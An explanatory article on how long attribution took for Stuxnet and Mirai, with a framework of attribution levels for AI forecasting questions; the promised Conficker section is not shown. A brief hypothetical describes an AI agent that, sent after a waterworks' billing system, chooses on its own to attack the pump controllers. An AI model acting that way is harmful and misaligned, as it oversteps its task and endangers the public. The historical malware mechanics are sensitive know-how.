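# How long it took to attribute Stuxnet, Mirai and Conficker, and what such delays mean for AI forecasting questions

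## What does it mean to attribute malware, and when does the clock start?

Attribution, in computer security, means establishing who is responsible for a piece of malware or an attack. It tends to come long after the damage. Researchers can quickly count the machines a new infection has reached, but the person behind it may stay unknown for years, and sometimes is never identified. Three well-known cases are Conficker, which began spreading through Windows computers in 2008; Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010; and Mirai, which took over cameras, routers and other household devices in 2016. The delay matters to people who forecast events in artificial intelligence (AI) because some of their questions depend on who or what caused an incident.

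Malware is software that does unwanted or harmful things on the computer it runs on. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without needing anyone to install it. A botnet is a group of infected machines that one party controls, usually through a command server, which is a computer the machines report to and take instructions from.

Finding the command server is often an early step in an investigation, but it rarely does much to identify the attackers, because they often use other people's computers. According to *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), the command infrastructure in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures ran through hijacked mail, gaming and university machines in the United States, Taiwan, Indonesia, India and China. The attackers also carelessly used internet addresses with links to North Korean businesses, which helped investigators.

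### Who did it, why, and whether a person was directing it

Up to three different parties can be responsible for malware. The author wrote the code, the operator used it in a given attack, and the sponsor, a state or group, ordered or paid for it.

Suppose a worm stops the pumps at a city waterworks. Dana wrote the worm two years ago and sold copies on a forum. Milo bought a copy, set it to use his own command server and used it to attack the waterworks. A foreign ministry paid him to do it. Dana is the author, Milo is the operator and the ministry is the sponsor.

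Any one of them could be identified without the others. A researcher might recognise Dana's habits from her older programs, but that wouldn't help identify Milo, since anyone on the forum could have bought a copy. Police might seize the command server and trace the logins to Milo, yet never learn who wrote the code or who paid. Or a clerk might leak the ministry's payment order, so that newspapers could name the sponsor while Milo is still known only by his nickname.

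Investigators can identify the sponsor of an operation without being sure who carried it out. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a case from 2013, when the security company Mandiant said with high confidence that a particular unit of the Chinese army was behind a seven-year espionage campaign. Mandiant had also profiled several of the hackers, but was far less sure of their real names. Under standard definitions, identifying the sponsor alone can count as attribution. ODNI's *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a lexicon from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defines attribution as determining the "perpetrators and/or sponsors" of an operation. States often deliberately work through hired or friendly hackers so that they can deny involvement more plausibly.

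Intent is what the responsible party wanted to achieve, not what the code can do or what it damaged. Even after Dana, Milo and the ministry have all been identified, nobody may know why the pumps stopped. The ministry may have wanted to cut off the city's water, or it may have wanted the customer records and a bug in Dana's code stopped the pumps by accident. The operator and the sponsor can also want different things. Lin describes subordinates who do what they think the leader wants and go further than the leader would have liked. Intent can become clearer before identity does, as when a ransom demand suggests that a still-anonymous sender wants money.

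Autonomy is the degree to which an AI system chose and carried out the steps of an action without human direction. In another version of the story, Milo types little more than an instruction to an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers in pursuit of a goal) to get into the waterworks' billing system, and the agent picks the pump controllers as its way in. Investigators might learn from its logs that no person chose the pumps, even if the account is under a false name and they never find Milo. Or the police might arrest Milo but find the logs gone. They would then have only his word that the AI did it, and he would have a strong motive to say so.

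An autonomous attack can still have an operator. Lin allowed for a perpetrator that is only a program, "set by someone to run autonomously", but whoever set it running matters as much as the program. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that AI systems working with little or no human intervention obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally rested.

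### Five kinds of attribution

"Attributed" can describe anything from a hacker's boast to a court case. The table below uses the five kinds of attribution distinguished in the *Attribution Tracker* of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC). EuRepoC is a free database that covers more than 4,000 incidents, according to *European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)*, the project page of the German foreign-policy institute SWP. The last column also draws on Lin and on Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*.

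| Kind | Typical form | Usual standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A report, mostly from a security company, that infers the origin from the attackers' tools and methods | Forensic evidence, with no common method or scale of confidence |
| Unofficial political | A leak, or an official talking to a reporter | None that a reader can test |
| Official political | A government speech or press release | Often an intelligence judgment of low, moderate or high confidence; no settled international standard |
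| Legal | An indictment, an arrest, sanctions or a lawsuit | Verifiable evidence; in the US, at least probable cause for an indictment and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction |
| Self-attribution | A claim by the attacker, for instance on social media | The attacker's word |

EuRepoC notes that official political attribution usually comes with less evidence than a technical or legal attribution. Under the intelligence agencies' own guidelines, even a "high confidence" judgment can be wrong. Eichensehr would like international law to require governments to publish enough evidence for others to check their accusations, but the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted any such rule. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, the US government gives the most detail in technical alerts and less in press releases, with indictments usually somewhere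 in between.

Technical attribution also has weaknesses. Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 notable attacks and found no standard method for weighing evidence across them. Lin adds that a report naming a culprit is good advertising for a security company, which gives it a reason to publish before its competitors.

Self-attribution is easy for the attacker, who may be lying. Hacktivists claim attacks for publicity, and criminals claim them to frighten victims into paying. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and covered its social media accounts with the slogans of a "Cyber Caliphate", as if the Islamic State had done it. Many people believed them. By June the security company FireEye had traced the attack to APT28, a group with links to the Russian government.

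### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The clock could start at the malware's release, at its first infection, or at its public discovery, when a company, a victim or a newspaper first reports it.

The choice of starting date can change the answer a good deal. Suppose Milo released a worm in January, it infected its first machine in February, a security company publicly described it in October, and the same company named Milo as its author the following April. Attribution took fifteen months counting from release, fourteen from first infection, and six from public discovery.

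In its codebook, EuRepoC (2023) dates an incident from the earliest access to the target's network, or the earliest attempt at access. A phishing attack, such as a deceptive email, therefore starts when the message arrives. This means EuRepoC's figures for how long attribution takes include the time before anyone noticed the attack, which can be weeks or even years according to Davis and colleagues.

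From here on, the clock starts at public discovery, and the attribution lag is the time from then to a stated level of attribution. A lag given without its level means very little. The clock starts at public discovery mainly because anyone can look up that date, whereas investigators have to reconstruct the dates of release and first infection afterwards and may revise both.

Starting the clock at the first public report leaves out the time malware ran undetected, so malware that ran for three years can show the same lag as malware that ran for three days. It also leaves out any private investigation before that report. If a company investigates for a year and then publishes the malware and its maker's name together, the lag is zero. The lag is also zero when an attacker announces an attack under their own name. The date of discovery can itself be unclear, because the first public report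 may describe only a malfunction. As Lin points out, investigators must first work out that something has gone wrong, and then whether malice or an accident explains it.

The earliest point at which the clock can stop is the first public identification, meaning the first published, reasoned claim that names the responsible party and later holds up. The claim has to hold up because otherwise, in cases like TV5Monde, the clock would have stopped almost at once, with the wrong culprit named. This means nobody can be sure on the day a claim is published that it is the first public identification, since later evidence may overturn it. Lin observes more generally that early judgments deserve less belief than later ones because they are made with less information.

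Official attribution is a government's public statement of who was responsible. It often comes later and may not come at all. Eichensehr observes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that companies and other private bodies are often faster than governments and give more detail. A government can also have extensive evidence and decide to say nothing. After the 2015 theft of 21.5 million personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, most observers blamed China, but two years later Davis and colleagues still found no formal accusation from Washington. The time to official attribution therefore depends on a government's willingness to name those responsible as well as on the investigation.

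The strictest stopping point is a legal finding, meaning a guilty plea or conviction for the act in question. This is narrower than EuRepoC's "legal" category, which also includes indictments and sanctions. For example, when attacks flooded the websites of American banks from 2012, US officials at first only leaked their suspicion of Iran. An indictment of Iranian state actors followed in March 2016. It was an official attribution but not a legal finding, because an indictment only brings charges.

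The time a case takes can depend heavily on the level of attribution. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, noticed intruders in the laboratory's computers. His investigation took months and led to the attackers' identification and arrest. They were tried in West Germany in 1990. The case took months if we count only the investigation, or about four years if we count up to the trial.

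### What a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question asks people to estimate the probability of a future event, and a platform later scores their estimates against what happened. To be scored, the question needs four parts. The criteria define what counts as a yes. The deadline is the date by which the criteria must be met. The resolution source is the publication or body whose account is treated as final. The resolver is the person or panel that reads the source, applies the criteria and closes the question.

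The question "Will a single piece of malware infect more than one million devices before 1 January 2028?" can be resolved without anyone knowing who wrote the malware. The resolution source could be a named security company's published counts, and the resolver can close the question once the count passes one million.

The question could also require that the infections be "caused by an AI system acting without human direction". The infections would be as easy to count as before, but the question would now have an attribution condition, a part of the criteria that requires someone to establish authorship, intent or autonomy. Somebody would have to show that an AI system ran the attack and that no person was directing it. The second is a negative, and the best evidence for it may be in logs that only the operator or an AI company holds.

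The phrase "without human direction" is also vague. Milo gave his agent a goal, and the agent chose the pumps. A resolver could reasonably decide that the agent acted without human direction because no person picked the steps, or that it didn't because a person picked the victim. The criteria should also specify which kind of attribution is enough. Accepting "credible media reports" would let a leak from an unnamed official count, while requiring a court finding could keep the question open for years.

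Finally, suppose that the worm appears in November 2027 and passes a million devices in December, and that a security company publishes convincing proof of the AI system's role in March 2028. The plain question resolves yes, on time. The other question's resolution depends on whether the proof, as well as the attack, had to exist by the deadline, and on the platform's rules for late answers. If the proof had to exist by then, a forecaster needs to estimate both how likely such an attack is and how quickly somebody will prove the AI system's role.

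## How long did it take to learn who built Stuxnet?

It took seven months for a newspaper to report that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, and almost two years for a detailed account of the operation to appear. Neither government has confirmed its involvement. Analysts understood the worm's purpose before they knew who had made it, because they could work out the target from the code.

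The clock starts on 17 June 2010, when VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm. That date comes from the timeline in Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*, a technical report by the American security company. The news reached a wide audience only on 15 July, when the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about it, according to Gupta, in *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare*. Symantec's own summary gives July as the month of discovery, and anyone who counts from then will get lags about a month shorter than these:

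| Date | Months since discovery | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2010 | 0 | The worm's existence |
| 6 August 2010 | 1.6 | Its ability to alter industrial controllers and hide the change |
| 13 September 2010 | 2.9 | An analysis presenting it as a tool for sabotage |
| 12 November 2010 | 4.9 | The type and speed of the motors it attacked |
| 22 December 2010 | 6.2 | A likely link to about 1,000 broken centrifuges in Iran |
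| 15 January 2011 | 7.0 | A newspaper report of a joint American and Israeli project |
| 1 June 2012 | 23.5 | A detailed account of the operation, code-named Olympic Games |
| July 2026 | about 192 | Still no admission by any government |

### Working out the target from the code

Analysts at first suspected that the worm was meant to steal industrial secrets, according to the Dutch trade press article *Worm heeft Iraanse kernreactor als doelwit* (Computable, 2010). Stuxnet spread through Windows computers, but it searched for machines running Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. A controller is a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps or motors. In August Symantec reported that the worm could put its own code on a controller and hide it. The worm replaced the file Step 7 uses to communicate with the controller, so an engineer who checked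 the controller's program would see nothing wrong.

This suggested sabotage but did not identify the target. Ralph Langner, who ran a small control-security company in Hamburg, had his staff run the worm on a rack of Siemens controllers. According to *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), they found that it attacked only when it detected one specific configuration. Langner published his analysis on 13 September. In a press release, which appeared three days later in Control Global's *Another Stuxnet release from Ralph Langner* (2010), he called Stuxnet "directed sabotage involving insider knowledge" and suggested that the target could be a nuclear power plant.

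Langner's best guess at the target was Bushehr, Iran's new nuclear power station. He gave his reasons in The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm mystery*, published on 24 September. Most infections were in Iran, and Bushehr used Siemens equipment. Russian contractors were probably carrying USB sticks in and out, and a press photograph from inside the plant showed a warning that its Siemens software was unlicensed. These were good reasons to think someone could attack Bushehr and might want to, but they had little to do with what the code did once it reached a controller.

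Frank Rieger, a researcher at a Berlin encryption company, told the same newspaper that the target was more likely Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Natanz had thousands of identical centrifuges, machines that spin fast to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. The worm seemed designed to take over many identical controllers one after another, whereas Bushehr had many controllers doing different jobs. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, also found no evidence pointing to Bushehr.

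Rieger's guess held up, but to support it someone had to identify the machines at the other end of the controllers. Symantec couldn't do this until a Dutch expert in Profibus, a standard network for industrial equipment, answered its public call for help. The company announced the result in Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough*. The main attack went ahead only if the worm found all of the following:

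- A Siemens S7-315-2 controller with a particular Profibus module.
- At least 33 frequency converter drives, which set the speed of motors, made by Fararo Paya in Tehran or Vacon in Finland.
- Drives running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz, which the worm monitored for about 13 days before it did anything.

It then raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and let the motors run normally for about 27 days. Next it sent a command to cut the frequency to 2 Hz, and 50 minutes later it sent another to restore it to 1,064 Hz. The cycle began again after about another 27 days.

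Few industrial processes need motors that run so fast. Symantec noted that the United States controls exports of efficient drives that run above 600 Hz because they can be used to enrich uranium. Together with the Tehran manufacturer, this made an Iranian enrichment plant the obvious candidate, but it wasn't proof. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, dated the finding to 12 November and warned that such drives have many other uses.

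Better evidence came from Natanz. In December the Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakdowns would explain. Langner had found a section of code that seemed to send commands to 984 linked machines. According to Broad and colleagues, international inspectors who visited Natanz in late 2009 had found exactly 984 machines out of service.

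Stuxnet's code for attacking a larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, took longer to understand. Markoff (2010) reported Langner's view that the worm contained two "digital warheads", one for centrifuges and one for the steam turbines at Bushehr. Symantec thought the S7-417 code was unfinished, and Langner disagreed, according to *Symantec dossier updated* (2011), a post on an industrial security blog. Symantec later recovered a 2007 version of Stuxnet in which this code was complete. That code closed valves on the centrifuges at Natanz, so the explanation no longer involved Bushehr.

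Knowing the target also didn't fully reveal the intent. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that Stuxnet had failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded if they wanted to break a limited number unnoticed. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the code alone. The best evidence came from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), in which people involved in the operation said they had hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. American officials had also wanted to persuade Israel that sabotage was working, so that it wouldn't bomb the plant. Outsiders had a good idea of the target within five months, but this account of the motives came more than eighteen months after that.

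### From suspicion to Olympic Games

Stuxnet looked like a government's work before there was much evidence about which government. Schneier cited estimates that eight to ten people had spent six months writing it. It exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about. Such flaws lose much of their use once someone discovers them, so a criminal group would have done better to save some for other attacks. A criminal group would also have threatened sabotage to extort money, rather than carrying it out as Stuxnet did.

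Suspicion soon fell on Israel and the United States, the countries most alarmed by Iran's nuclear programme. The Christian Science Monitor noted in September 2010 that China, Russia and France presumably had the necessary skills too. Some people took a number in the code as a sign of Israeli involvement because it can be read as 9 May 1979, the date Iran executed a prominent Jewish businessman. Symantec warned against drawing conclusions from this, since attackers have good reason to plant clues that implicate someone else.

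On 15 January 2011 Broad and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli project, citing computer scientists, nuclear experts and former officials. An anonymous American expert on nuclear intelligence told them that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges like Iran's. They reported that the tests took place at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Avner Cohen, a historian of that programme, thought he saw "a strong Israeli signature" but said he had no specific knowledge of Israel's role.

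The reporters called the Dimona tests and related American work some of the strongest clues so far, but wrote that exactly who had built the worm was still the chief mystery. An announcement from Cohen's institution, Middlebury's *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry*, described the sabotage effort as "speculated-upon but not officially confirmed". Still, the Times article named the two sponsors, gave reasons and has held up. It therefore counts as the first public identification of the sponsors, with a lag of seven months, but it didn't identify the people who wrote the code or got it into the plant.

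Sanger published the fuller account on 1 June 2012. He reported that the operation began in 2006 under President George W. Bush. The attackers first used a small program to map the plant's control systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, then wrote the worm with Unit 8200, its Israeli military counterpart. American laboratories tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Spies and unwitting employees got the worm into Natanz, some of them using USB sticks, and the first attacks came in 2008. President Obama expanded the programme and ordered it to continue after the worm spread around the world in the summer of 2010.

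Sanger based this on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials and outside experts. None would be named because the operation was still highly classified. He wrote that forensic study of the code had reached no conclusion about who was responsible. Readers had no documents or technical evidence to check, so they had to trust the newspaper and its sources. The *Washington Post* published its own report at about the same time, also citing officials. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) presented the two reports together.

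Some details of Sanger's account fit poorly with other evidence. His sources said the worm escaped when an engineer took an infected computer out of Natanz. But each copy of Stuxnet recorded the machines it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Gupta describes the five as suppliers to Natanz, which suggests the worm spread around the world from them and not from the plant. Sanger's sources also dated the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the weeks after the worm's discovery, roughly half a year later than the losses in the institute's report. These discrepancies give little reason to doubt who sponsored the attack, but they are a reason to be careful with any question that depends on exactly how it happened.

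Later events made the central claim more credible. In June 2013 news organisations reported that the Justice Department was investigating James Cartwright, a retired general whom Sanger had described as an architect of the operation, over the leak of classified information about it. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2015 that the investigation had stalled because officials feared that a prosecution could force the government to confirm a joint operation with Israel. They would have had little reason to fear this if the story had been false.

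Some technical evidence followed in 2015, when the security company Kaspersky Lab reported that the Equation Group, a hacking group that many researchers link to the NSA, had used two of Stuxnet's Windows exploits before Stuxnet did. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or working closely together. The report came nearly five years after the worm's discovery and still linked the code to a group rather than to named individuals.

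How the worm got into Natanz is less settled. In September 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who supplied information about the plant and helped get Stuxnet inside. In January 2024 Modderkolk reported in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the agent was instead a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. Van Sabben died in January 2009, five months before the earliest sample in Symantec's 2011 dossier, so he could only have brought in an earlier version. More than thirteen years after Stuxnet was discovered, journalists were still revising their account of who carried it into the plant, though they had long agreed on its sponsors.

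### Three ways to resolve the same question

If a forecasting platform had asked in July 2010 whether the United States had helped build Stuxnet, and had kept the question open for as long as necessary, the answer would have depended on the standard of proof.

If credible reporting was enough, the answer is yes. A lenient resolver could have closed the question on 15 January 2011, after seven months. A stricter one could reasonably have waited until 1 June 2012, because the reporters had called the worm's authorship a mystery in 2011 and most of their evidence was indirect. The later date is easier to defend, since two newspapers had accounts from officials by then. The lag could therefore differ by more than sixteen months under the same standard.

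Official attribution is harder to judge, because the criteria would have to specify which government counts. The United States and Israel have never acknowledged the operation. At a conference before the January 2011 article, Gary Samore, Obama's chief adviser on weapons of mass destruction, avoided a question about Stuxnet, then said with a smile that he was glad to hear about Iran's centrifuge troubles, which was a strong hint but not an admission. In April 2026 the Slovenian article *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026) noted that the two countries' intelligence agencies still didn't admit their part. In July WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) reported that no government had openly claimed responsibility. A question that required an admission would still be unresolved after sixteen years.

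In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said only that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites. In April 2011 Gholamreza Jalali, who led Iran's civil defence organisation, blamed the United States and Israel by name. Under a loosely worded standard for official attribution, Jalali's accusation could have resolved the question as yes after ten months. Many resolvers would have hesitated to rely on it, because Iran had obvious reasons to accuse those two countries whatever the evidence.

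Under a legal standard, Stuxnet is still unattributed, because nobody has pleaded guilty to the attack or been convicted of it. Cartwright pleaded guilty in October 2016 to lying to the FBI during the leak investigation, and Obama pardoned him three months later. A careless resolver might have mistaken that plea for a legal finding about Stuxnet. An actual legal finding is unlikely, because the two governments that would have to admit to the operation hold much of the evidence.

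## How long did it take to find the makers and users of Mirai?

Brian Krebs, the journalist who had brought Stuxnet to a wide audience, named Mirai's main author less than five months after the malware's discovery. The author and two partners later pleaded guilty. But it took more than four years for anyone to plead guilty to the best-known Mirai attack, on the internet company Dyn. The authors had published their code before that attack, so almost anyone could have used it.

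Criminals used Mirai mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines send a target so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, uses the code to explain how it spread. An infected device searched the internet for other devices and tried ten username and password pairs on each, picked from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the infected device sent it to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed Mirai. The malware infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, and Mirai botnets peaked at about 600,000 devices.

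The clock starts on 31 August 2016, the date that Antonakakis and colleagues give for the earliest reports. They saw Mirai itself from 1 August, so anyone who counts from its release will get lags a month longer than these:

| Date | Months since discovery | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2016 | 0 | The first public reports of Mirai appeared |
| 20 September 2016 | 0.7 | The attack on Krebs's website began |
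| 30 September 2016 | 1.0 | "Anna-senpai" published the source code |
| 21 October 2016 | 1.7 | Attackers disrupted Dyn |
| 18 January 2017 | 4.6 | Krebs named Paras Jha and Josiah White |
| 12 December 2017 | 15.4 | The guilty pleas of Jha, White and Dalton Norman became public |
| 9 December 2020 | 51.3 | The US Justice Department announced a guilty plea over the Dyn attack |

Some of these dates vary slightly between accounts. The attack on Krebs's site peaked on 21 September and forced the site offline on the 22nd, so accounts date it differently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* dates the Mirai pleas to 8 December 2017, while eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks* gives 5 December. This difference doesn't affect the lag, because the public learned of the pleas only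 when the Department unsealed them on 12 December.

### How Krebs got from Anna-senpai to Paras Jha

At first the only name attached to Mirai was Anna-senpai, the nickname of the person who posted its code on Hackforums, a site where mostly young hackers trade tools. Krebs spent months trying to identify that person and set out his case in KrebsOnSecurity (2017).

Much of it concerned the computer game Minecraft. A popular Minecraft server could earn its owner $50,000 a month, and players quickly moved elsewhere if it went down. Attackers therefore targeted the servers, and small companies sold the owners protection. Robert Coelho, an executive at one such company, ProxyPipe, told Krebs that attacks in 2015 had driven many of his customers to a competitor called ProTraf Solutions. Mirai knocked ProxyPipe offline in September 2016.

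ProTraf had only two people, its president Paras Jha and his partner Josiah White. White admitted to Krebs that he had written parts of Qbot, including the code that spread it. Qbot was an older botnet program that infected the same kinds of device as Mirai. ProTraf had something to gain from attacks on its competitors, and at least one of its owners had the skills. Krebs still needed evidence connecting either man to Anna-senpai.

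He found several overlaps with Jha:

- **Programming languages.** Anna-senpai had listed six on Hackforums, and all six were on Jha's LinkedIn page. They included Go, a less common language that Mirai's control software used.
- **An old nickname.** Jha had once published code as "dreadiscool". An account with that name on an anime site listed *Mirai Nikki* among nine series its owner had watched, and Anna-senpai had told Coelho that he named Mirai after that series.
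- **Similar code.** Coelho's business partner thought parts of Mirai looked like code that dreadiscool had posted online.
- **An email address.** Anna-senpai used one address to complain to hosting companies about rival botnets. Somebody had used the same address to open a Facebook account for "OG_Richard_Stallman", supposedly a computer engineering student who had started at Rutgers University in 2015. Jha was a student at Rutgers, and a person using the same nickname had boasted of attacking the university's network.
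- **An obscure registrar.** Anna-senpai had put the code on a web address registered through Namecentral, a company that had handled fewer than three dozen others in three years. Ammar Zuberi, a former ProTraf programmer, said that only five people knew about it, among them Jha, White and Zuberi himself.
- **A hidden server address.** OG_Richard_Stallman tried to extort money from a hosting company that had recently stopped using ProTraf. The attack that followed hit an internet address which the company kept hidden but which ProTraf knew from its earlier work.

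The programming languages and the anime were the weakest evidence, because many programmers know those languages and many other people watched *Mirai Nikki*. Krebs also made a mistake about one of the anime titles, which Jha pointed out. The similar code might have been much better evidence, but Krebs reported it only as the impression of a man whose company Mirai had attacked.

The email address was stronger evidence because it tied Anna-senpai to a second nickname and, through that, to Rutgers. But anyone can claim on Facebook to study at Rutgers, and somebody was planting false clues. In July 2016 an anonymous post had claimed to identify OG_Richard_Stallman as a person in Turkey. Krebs found the same Turkish address and phone number in a 2013 post about a different Hackforums nickname, which White used, and concluded that the identification was almost certainly fake.

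The most direct evidence came from Zuberi, who said he asked Jha in November 2016 whether he was behind Mirai, and Jha smiled and said yes. But Zuberi wasn't a neutral witness, because he had admitted hijacking internet addresses from ProxyPipe before he joined ProTraf and was, by his own account, one of the few people who could have used Namecentral. Jha denied confessing to Zuberi and denied writing Mirai, and told Krebs there weren't enough facts to blame him definitively.

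Jha was right that no single link proved much, but the case was persuasive because evidence from several people led back to the same two-man company. ProTraf could have been innocent only if there had been a run of coincidences, or if a rival who knew its business well had gone to a lot of trouble to frame it. Some coincidences do mean little, though. The owner of a different protection company quarrelled with Krebs on Skype six hours before the big attack on his site, and he wasn't among the men who later pleaded guilty.

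Krebs's article counts as the first public identification of Jha and White, with a lag of 4.6 months. But a careful resolver in January 2017 would have had one journalist's account of an attack on his own website, evidence that was mostly circumstantial, and a denial. The article also didn't name Dalton Norman, who had helped the other two find new flaws in devices.

### What the guilty pleas settled

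The FBI had been in touch with Jha well before Krebs published. Zuberi said that in November 2016 Jha showed him text messages from an agent who was investigating Mirai, and Jha confirmed to Krebs that an agent had contacted him. Krebs wrote in a reply to a reader's comment on the article that federal investigators seemed to have been far ahead of him. He added that the FBI rarely comments on a case before prosecutors are ready to bring charges, so the public could see none of this work.

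Eleven months after the article, the Justice Department announced that Jha, White and Norman had pleaded guilty to conspiracy in operating the Mirai botnet. Jha also pleaded guilty to attacking Rutgers between November 2014 and September 2016. These legal findings removed any serious doubt about who had made Mirai.

They also established that the motive was money. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported in December that, according to the plea agreements, the men rented their botnet to other criminals and used infected devices for click fraud, faking visits to online advertisements to collect the fees. The click fraud brought in about 200 bitcoin, then worth more than $180,000. Krebs added that Jha and White attacked companies and then either demanded money to stop or offered to sell them protection. According to the Justice Department, the click fraud used a second botnet, which Jha and Norman ran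 from December 2016 to February 2017, after giving up the original Mirai.

The reason for the Rutgers attacks is less clear. The attacker told a blogger that a client was paying him and that he would earn extra if the university bought DDoS protection. Zuberi thought Jha was just seeing how far he could go. The Department's announcement describes the damage but gives no motive.

### What changed when the code became public

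Even before Mirai's makers published it, they weren't the only people who chose its targets. Anna-senpai told Coelho that he rented out parts of the botnet from $5,000 a week. He said that one customer, angry about the arrest of a man who ran another DDoS service, had attacked Krebs's site while Anna-senpai was away. Krebs had exposed that service two weeks earlier. If the story is true, a customer chose the botnet's most famous early victim, not Jha and his partners. But the only source is Anna-senpai, who had good reason to blame a customer.

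Until the end of September 2016, an investigator who recognised Mirai in an attack had a fairly short list of suspects: its authors and their customers. On 30 September, Anna-senpai posted the source code on Hackforums. He wrote that he had made his money and that too many people were now looking at attacks from household devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) suggested another reason, noting that malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close. If police later find the code on an author's computer, he can say that he downloaded it like everyone else.

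After that, investigators who recognised Mirai could tell which program an attacker had used, but very little about who the attacker was. They had to look for things that still differed between users, such as the command servers. The same difficulty arises with AI models that anyone can download.

Antonakakis and colleagues did this on a large scale. They extracted the names of 67 command servers from samples of Mirai, looked up the internet addresses those names had pointed to, and then searched for other names that had used the same addresses. By repeating these steps, they sorted the servers into 33 groups with no names or addresses in common. One group belonged to the original botnet, which had attacked Krebs and the French hosting company OVH, and a different group had attacked Dyn.

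This was good evidence that the Dyn attackers ran their own botnet, but it didn't prove that they were different people. The researchers warned that they couldn't conclusively match each group of servers to a separate operator, since one person can run two botnets and keep them apart. However, 47 of the 484 command-server addresses they observed were themselves targets of Mirai attacks, which suggests that several rival operators were active.

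Even after the code was published, police found one later attacker in less than three months. In late November 2016 a Mirai variant cut off almost a million customers of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. Krebs described the attack as a failure that still caused the outage. Police arrested a suspect on 23 February 2017, and that July Krebs named him as Daniel Kaye, a British man. A German court convicted Kaye and gave him a suspended sentence.

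### Who attacked Dyn?

Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. When attackers overwhelmed Dyn's servers on 21 October 2016, people across the United States and Europe lost access to Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites, even though those sites were still running.

The same day, people speaking for Anonymous, New World Hackers and a group called SpainSquad told Politico that they had carried out the attack because Ecuador had cut off the internet access of Julian Assange, the WikiLeaks founder, who was living in its London embassy. They offered little evidence, and researchers doubted them. Others suspected a foreign government, with an American presidential election less than three weeks away. On 25 October President Obama said that investigators still had no idea who was responsible. The next day the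 security company Flashpoint suggested that the attackers were most likely amateurs using other people's tools.

Evidence about the target came sooner than evidence about the attackers, as it had with Stuxnet. Antonakakis and colleagues had been recording the orders from Mirai's command servers, and found that the Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation Network. Later orders that day listed Dyn and PlayStation addresses together, and the same botnet was also attacking Xbox Live and other gaming services. The researchers concluded in 2017 that the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies and had disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. Only 71% of the addresses in the Dyn attack matched known Mirai devices, compared with 96% in the attack on Krebs, so other machines may have taken part.

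When the guilty pleas of Mirai's makers became public that December, some journalists wrongly linked them to the attack on Dyn. Vanian (2017), in *Mirai Botnet*, wrote that the three men had pleaded guilty to charges related to the October 2016 attack that took down various websites. FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017) also linked the pleas to an attack that had cut off large parts of the internet. But the Justice Department didn't mention Dyn in its announcement. It said that the three men's involvement with the original Mirai had ended when Jha posted the code, and that other criminals had used variants since. If a forecasting question about Dyn had accepted credible media reports, a resolver could easily have closed it three years early.

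The plea that does cover the Dyn attack came in December 2020, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Minor Behind 2016 PlayStation DDoS Attacks* dates the announcement to the 9th. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, a person who was a minor in 2016 admitted conspiring to operate a botnet and to damage a computer intentionally. Court documents said that this person and others built their own variant of Mirai in September and October 2016 and used it on 21 October to try to take the PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period. The attack disrupted Dyn. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

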